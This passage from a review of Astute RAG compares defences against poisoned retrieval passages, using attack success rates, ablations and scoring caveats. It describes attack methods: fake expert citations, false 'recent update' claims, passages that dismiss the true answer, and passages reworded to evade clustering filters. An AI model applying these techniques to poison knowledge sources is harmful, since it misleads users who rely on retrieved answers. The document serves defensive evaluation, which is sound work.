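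The comparison was not quite even. Wang, Prasad and colleagues changed Astute RAG's last step to ask for all correct answers, but they gave it no worked example. Their plain prompt and MADAM-RAG's final prompt both included one, the Michael Jordan question, which showed how to keep two true answers and reject a false one. The example probably helped most on AmbigDocs, so some of Astute RAG's loss there may be due to the prompt and not the method. The consolidation instructions also remained unchanged. They describe documents as consistent or conflicting, with no category for documents about different people, so a model following them could easily reject a true answer about one of the two Jordans.

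Further tests with Llama, on 200-question subsets, varied the number of documents supporting each answer. In one test, questions had two right answers, one supported by a single document and the other by up to three. Both plain RAG and Astute RAG did worse as the imbalance grew, since the models tended to drop the answer with less support. In another test, each of two right answers had one document, and the researchers added one to three documents supporting the same false answer. Both methods' scores fell by 46%. Astute RAG's final prompt tells the model to weigh agreement between documents, which can favor a false answer that several documents repeat.

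MADAM-RAG tries to avoid this by giving each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another copy summarises the answers, and the agents can then revise theirs, for up to three rounds. This way, an agent can argue for the right answer even if only one document supports it. MADAM-RAG had the best score in every column of the table, though its scores also fell as the number of false documents grew.

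It did much worse on ordinary questions in a later study, *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), which rebuilt it with GPT-5-mini and tested it on 921 NQ questions for which the search had found a document with the right answer. With no false documents added, it scored 56.6%, against 92.0% for plain RAG. It offered several answers without choosing on 29.6% of questions and gave no definite answer on another 11.7%, but it rarely gave a wrong answer. Listing every candidate scores well on AmbigDocs but is a failure when the question has one answer. Korn warns that his version may understate the method's performance, because he used a different model and his agents saw each other's raw responses instead of a summary. Agents also see raw responses in the original researchers' published code, although their paper describes a summary.

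Scores on constructed conflicts can also depend on the wording of the test documents. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a related system for conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The system extracts an answer from each document and groups the answers with fixed rules. On a test set derived from RAMDocs, it beat models that read all the documents in one call. But a simple rule-based extractor got a perfect score on the same set, which showed that the documents followed regular templates. On a version rewritten in more natural language, the system scored lower than the single-call models.

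## Resistance to deliberately poisoned passages

Unlike the false documents in those tests, poisoned passages come from an attacker, who picks a question and a wrong answer in advance and plants passages to match. For the attack to succeed, the search engine has to return a planted passage for the question, and the model has to rely on it over the other passages and its own knowledge. Attackers in the studies below can add text to the document collection, much as anyone can edit a wiki or publish a web page, but they can't change the question, the search engine or the model. Some planted passages only assert the wrong answer. Others cite invented experts, present the wrong answer as a recent update, or contain instructions addressed to the model.

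The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attacked questions whose output contains the attacker's answer}}{\text{all attacked questions}}$$

Clean accuracy is accuracy when no passages are poisoned. Clean accuracy and attack success rate both matter, because a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

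Wang and colleagues gave malicious passages as one reason for building Astute RAG, but they never ran a poisoning attack on it. The evidence comes from later groups that tested Astute RAG for comparison when presenting a rival defence or a new attack. These groups have some interest in showing that existing defences are weak.

### One planted passage or several

Zhou and colleagues compared Astute RAG with plain RAG and their own defence, TrustRAG, using three kinds of attack on three question sets. They planted one poisoned passage per question and usually retrieved five passages. With GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded on 14% to 48% of questions against plain RAG, 2% to 22% against Astute RAG and 1% to 8% against TrustRAG. Astute RAG's protection did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. It scored 80% to 85%, compared with 76% to 82% for plain RAG and 84% to 89% for TrustRAG.

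They also planted more passages per question. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B on NQ when the planted passages assert the wrong answer.

| Planted passages, as a share of five | Plain RAG | RobustRAG | Astute RAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| 40% | 93 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| 60% | 97 | 63 | 19 | 1 |
| 80% | 98 | 75 | 24 | 1 |
| 100% | 98 | 83 | 29 | 2 |

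At a share of 100%, Astute RAG answered 61% of the questions correctly, while plain RAG answered 2%. The search doesn't always return every planted passage, so a few unpoisoned passages may have helped, but many of the correct answers must have come from the model's own knowledge. On HotpotQA, attack success against Astute RAG rose from 16% to 41% as the share grew. Some increase is expected, since the model weighs agreement between passages, and planted passages agree because the same attacker wrote them.

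Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, ran a similar comparison on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with one planted passage among ten. Averaging their results over the three models, three attacks and three question sets gives these percentages:

| Method | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 43 | 76 |
| RobustRAG | 16 | 67 |
| Astute RAG | 15 | 75 |
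| TrustRAG | 14 | 74 |
| RAGSentinel | 6 | 70 |

Attack success against Astute RAG ranged from 3% to 28% in the individual tests. RAGSentinel, the researchers' own defence, runs each passage through a separate small model, measures how the passage changes that model's internal state, and discards the passages that differ most from the majority. It let the fewest attacks through but lowered clean accuracy by about six points, compared with about one for Astute RAG. RAGSentinel also assumes that planted passages are a minority of those retrieved. Astute RAG does not formally require this, but it gets weaker as the number of planted passages grows.

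### Filtering before consolidation

TrustRAG's advantage in the first of these comparisons grew with the number of planted passages because it detects them by their similarity to each other. Passages written to promote the same answer to the same question tend to be alike. TrustRAG therefore converts each retrieved passage into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorts the passages into two clusters, and removes a cluster whose members are too similar. A single planted passage has no others to match and may be grouped with genuine ones, so TrustRAG also compares wording and keeps clusters whose passages share little text.

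After the filter, TrustRAG works much like Astute RAG, with a memory passage and a consolidation step, but its prompts encourage more suspicion. They tell the model to exclude documents that look like manipulative instructions and warn it that external information may be untrustworthy.

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of TrustRAG to see what each contributed. These are attack success rates in percent for Llama 3.1 8B on NQ, with Astute RAG added for comparison.

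| Version | 20% planted | 100% planted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 73 | 98 |
| TrustRAG's filter alone | 50 | 6 |
| TrustRAG without the filter | 18 | 39 |
| TrustRAG without the memory passage | 34 | 3 |
| Full TrustRAG | 9 | 2 |
| Astute RAG | 11 | 29 |

The filter provides most of the protection when there are many planted passages, but very little when there is only one, where protection comes mainly from consolidation and the model's own knowledge. Leaving out the memory passage raised attack success from 9% to 34%, which is good evidence for Astute RAG's central idea of combining the model's own knowledge with retrieved passages.

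Without its filter, TrustRAG did worse than Astute RAG in both columns, and also on HotpotQA, so the suspicious wording doesn't seem to explain TrustRAG's advantage. Adding a similar filter in front of Astute RAG might give much the same protection, although Zhou and colleagues did not test that combination.

Astute RAG treats agreement between passages as support, but a clustering filter treats close agreement as a warning sign, so it can remove honest sources that agree. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, built a filter that retrieves ten passages and removes the most suspicious cluster of three or more. With GPT-4o and either three or five planted passages, it kept attack success at or below 13%. But when the researchers filled clean search results with paraphrases of correct passages, the filter removed many of them and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. They also warn that the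 filter may fail when the search returns only a few planted passages. They did not test Astute RAG.

Some other filters, by contrast, catch a single planted passage but miss several. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the search engine's relevance scores. On HotpotQA, two of these caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of 96 that used five. With five, the planted passages dominated the results, so they no longer stood out.

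Attackers can also adapt to a filter. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made planted passages less alike so that they would not form a tight cluster. Compared with ordinary planted passages, this raised attack success against TrustRAG on HotpotQA from 6% to 24% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 4% to 8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Astute RAG has no clustering step to evade, but it also lacks the protection that clustering provides.

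### Protection varies sharply by model

The broadest test of Astute RAG against poisoning gives a much less even picture. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tried five attacks on six models and three question sets, with 100 questions for each combination. Each attack planted a single passage, and the model received five passages in all. The researchers used only questions that plain RAG had answered correctly before the attack. Averaging the 15 results for each model gives these attack success rates, in percent:

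| Model | No defence | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | Astute RAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 20 | 57 | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 40 | 57 | 26 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 60 | 58 | 30 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 70 | 58 | 55 | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69 | 21 | 53 | 58 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46 | 17 | 33 | 43 | 9 |

With GPT-5.2, Astute RAG was the best of the defences, and no attack succeeded on more than 12% of the questions in any set. With DeepSeek-V4-flash, it made almost no difference.

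Averaged over the six models, Astute RAG cut the success rate of passages containing direct instructions from 74% to 26%. It was less effective against DenialRAG, the researchers' own attack, whose success rate fell from 76% to 47%. A DenialRAG passage mentions the right answer and dismisses it as a common mistake. This may be hard for a method based on comparing sources to handle, because the passage offers an explanation for why the other sources disagree.

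Differences in knowledge could partly explain why results vary between models. A stronger model is more likely to produce the right answer from its training and to evaluate the evidence well, which would fit GPT-5.2's result. But Astute RAG worked much better with Llama 3.1 8B than with Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, and much better with GPT-4o-mini than with the newer GPT-5-mini.

InstructRAG, which in this test mainly added sceptical instructions to the prompt, cut the rates for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash to 21% and 17%, so both models were able to resist many of the planted passages. Their worse results with Astute RAG must therefore come from something in its procedure, or in how the researchers ran or scored it. The two models may often have declined to write a passage from memory, as the prompt allows when a model is unsure, which would have left only the other retrieved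 passages to counter the planted one. Counts of how often each model declined would help to settle this.

The results for Mistral 7B also conflict with those of Quan and colleagues. Both groups tested the model with passages that assert a wrong answer and with passages that contain instructions. The attacks succeeded against Astute RAG 3% to 17% of the time in Quan and colleagues' tests and 19% to 57% of the time in those of Zhurekbay and colleagues. They also worked better against plain RAG in the second study, where four other passages accompanied the planted one, compared with nine in the first. That probably accounts for some of the gap, though the two groups may also have implemented Astute RAG differently.

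### Mentioning an answer and giving it

Scoring could be another cause. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's response. This works well enough for a system that replies with a short answer, but Astute RAG has the model propose an answer for each group of passages before choosing one. In the *Alvin and the Chipmunks* example, the full response correctly chose Jason Lee but also named Zachary Levi. If Levi had been an attacker's answer, a search of the whole response would have counted the attack as successful.

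Zhurekbay and colleagues do not specify in their definition whether they searched only Astute RAG's final answer. If they searched full responses from every model, GPT-5.2's 8% is surprisingly low, unless that model tended to leave out the rejected candidates. They may instead have used a program that extracts the final answer when a model follows the requested format and searches the full response when it doesn't. This is only a guess, but such a program would penalise some models much more than others.

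The results from Zhou and colleagues and from Quan and colleagues allow a partial check. If they had searched full responses, many correct ones would have contained both the right answer and the attacker's, and so counted towards both accuracy and attack success. The two rates would then often add up to well over 100%. For Astute RAG, the sum never exceeds 101% in Zhou and colleagues' results or 97% in Quan and colleagues', so rejected candidates seem unlikely to have inflated those figures much. The same check isn't possible for Zhurekbay and colleagues' results, because they report only attack success for the defences.

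Dahal and Xiong show how much string matching can overstate an attack's success. They tested an adapted version of TrustRAG with Llama 3 8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, planting one passage for each. By string matching, the attack succeeded on 60 questions with the defence and 60 without it, so TrustRAG appeared useless. It had stopped 20 attacks but seemed to let 20 new ones succeed. When the researchers read the responses in those 20 new cases, only six endorsed the wrong answer. The other 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence.

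They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer, and it found 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. On NQ, a version of RobustRAG did slightly better than TrustRAG by string matching (42 successful attacks to 46) but much worse by the judge's verdicts (20 endorsements to 7). The judge agreed with human readers on 64 of the 69 responses for which it gave a definite verdict, but it was uncertain about another 26. Still, TrustRAG's consolidation step is so similar to Astute RAG's that the problem with string matching could easily affect both.

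In the judged results, adding a plain instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements of the attacker's answer from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on NQ. InstructRAG's sceptical instructions had helped in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, so the effect of a warning evidently depends on its wording, the model or both.

String matching doesn't always mislead. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports the same overall pattern whether string matching or a language model judges the answers. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which describes another defence, counts an attack as successful only when a judge finds that the response endorses the attacker's answer. For Astute RAG, the simplest way to avoid misleading matches would be to score the final answer separately from the reasoning before it.

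String matching can also record a successful attack when there was no attack. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA responses contained the attacker's chosen answer even with clean passages and no defence. Some of the successes that remain under any defence may therefore be ordinary errors or incidental mentions of the wrong name.

### What RobustRAG gives up

RobustRAG had the lowest average attack success rate with five of the six models that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested. Its rate also varied little between attacks, as one would expect when the model reads each passage separately and persuasive wording in a passage can affect only that passage's vote.

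But this isolation lowers clean accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, RobustRAG scored 45% on NQ and 56% on MS-MARCO without any attack, compared with 81% and 85% for Astute RAG. The loss was smaller with Llama 3.1 8B, where RobustRAG scored 61% on NQ and Astute RAG 75%. Quan and colleagues found an average gap of eight points, with almost identical attack success. If attacks are rare, a loss of that size could easily cause more wrong or missing answers than the defence prevents. If one question in 100 is under attack, a defence that stopped every attack would save at most one answer in 100, while an eight-point drop in clean accuracy would lose about eight.

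That trade looks better where a false answer would do serious harm and a missing one would not. But RobustRAG's guarantee covers only a limited number of planted passages. When there are many, they win its vote, and in Zhou and colleagues' NQ tests the attack success rate reached 83%, compared with 29% for Astute RAG. Jiao and colleagues found a similar weakness with Llama 2 13B on NQ, where attack success rose from 30% with three planted passages among ten to 76% with five. Astute RAG also uses the model's memory, which the attacker can't alter, however many passages are false.

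### Facts the model cannot know

Memory offers that protection only for facts the model has learned. HotpotQA, NQ and MS-MARCO are old, public question sets, so they favour defences that rely on the model's memory. Jung and colleagues also tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, whose questions concern invented events that no model could have learned about in training. They used Llama 3.1 8B and ran no attack. Plain RAG answered 29% of the questions correctly, TrustRAG 6%, and the model without any passages 3%. TrustRAG had removed 91% of the retrieved documents. On HotpotQA it removed only 13%, and accuracy was 44%, compared with 49% for plain RAG.

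These results are for TrustRAG and don't carry over directly to Astute RAG, which Jung and colleagues did not test. They blame the loss mainly on TrustRAG's clustering filter, which Astute RAG lacks, although changing the filter's threshold still left accuracy between 4% and 13%. Astute RAG also lets the model decline to write anything from memory, in which case no remembered answer should contradict useful search results. The greater danger is a fact that has changed since training, because the model may confidently write down the old answer and count it as evidence against a correct new page.

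Attackers can exploit the same uncertainty, because a model can't tell from memory whether a fact has since changed. When no defence was used, passages that presented the wrong answer as a recent update were the most effective of the five attacks on GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested. These passages succeeded 79% of the time on average, against 55% for the next most effective attack.

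With Astute RAG, GPT-5.2 adopted these false updates on only 4% to 8% of questions. That is strong protection if the model was weighing the evidence, but it may simply tend to reject any claim of a recent change. A fair test would include both true and false updates and measure how often the model accepts each.
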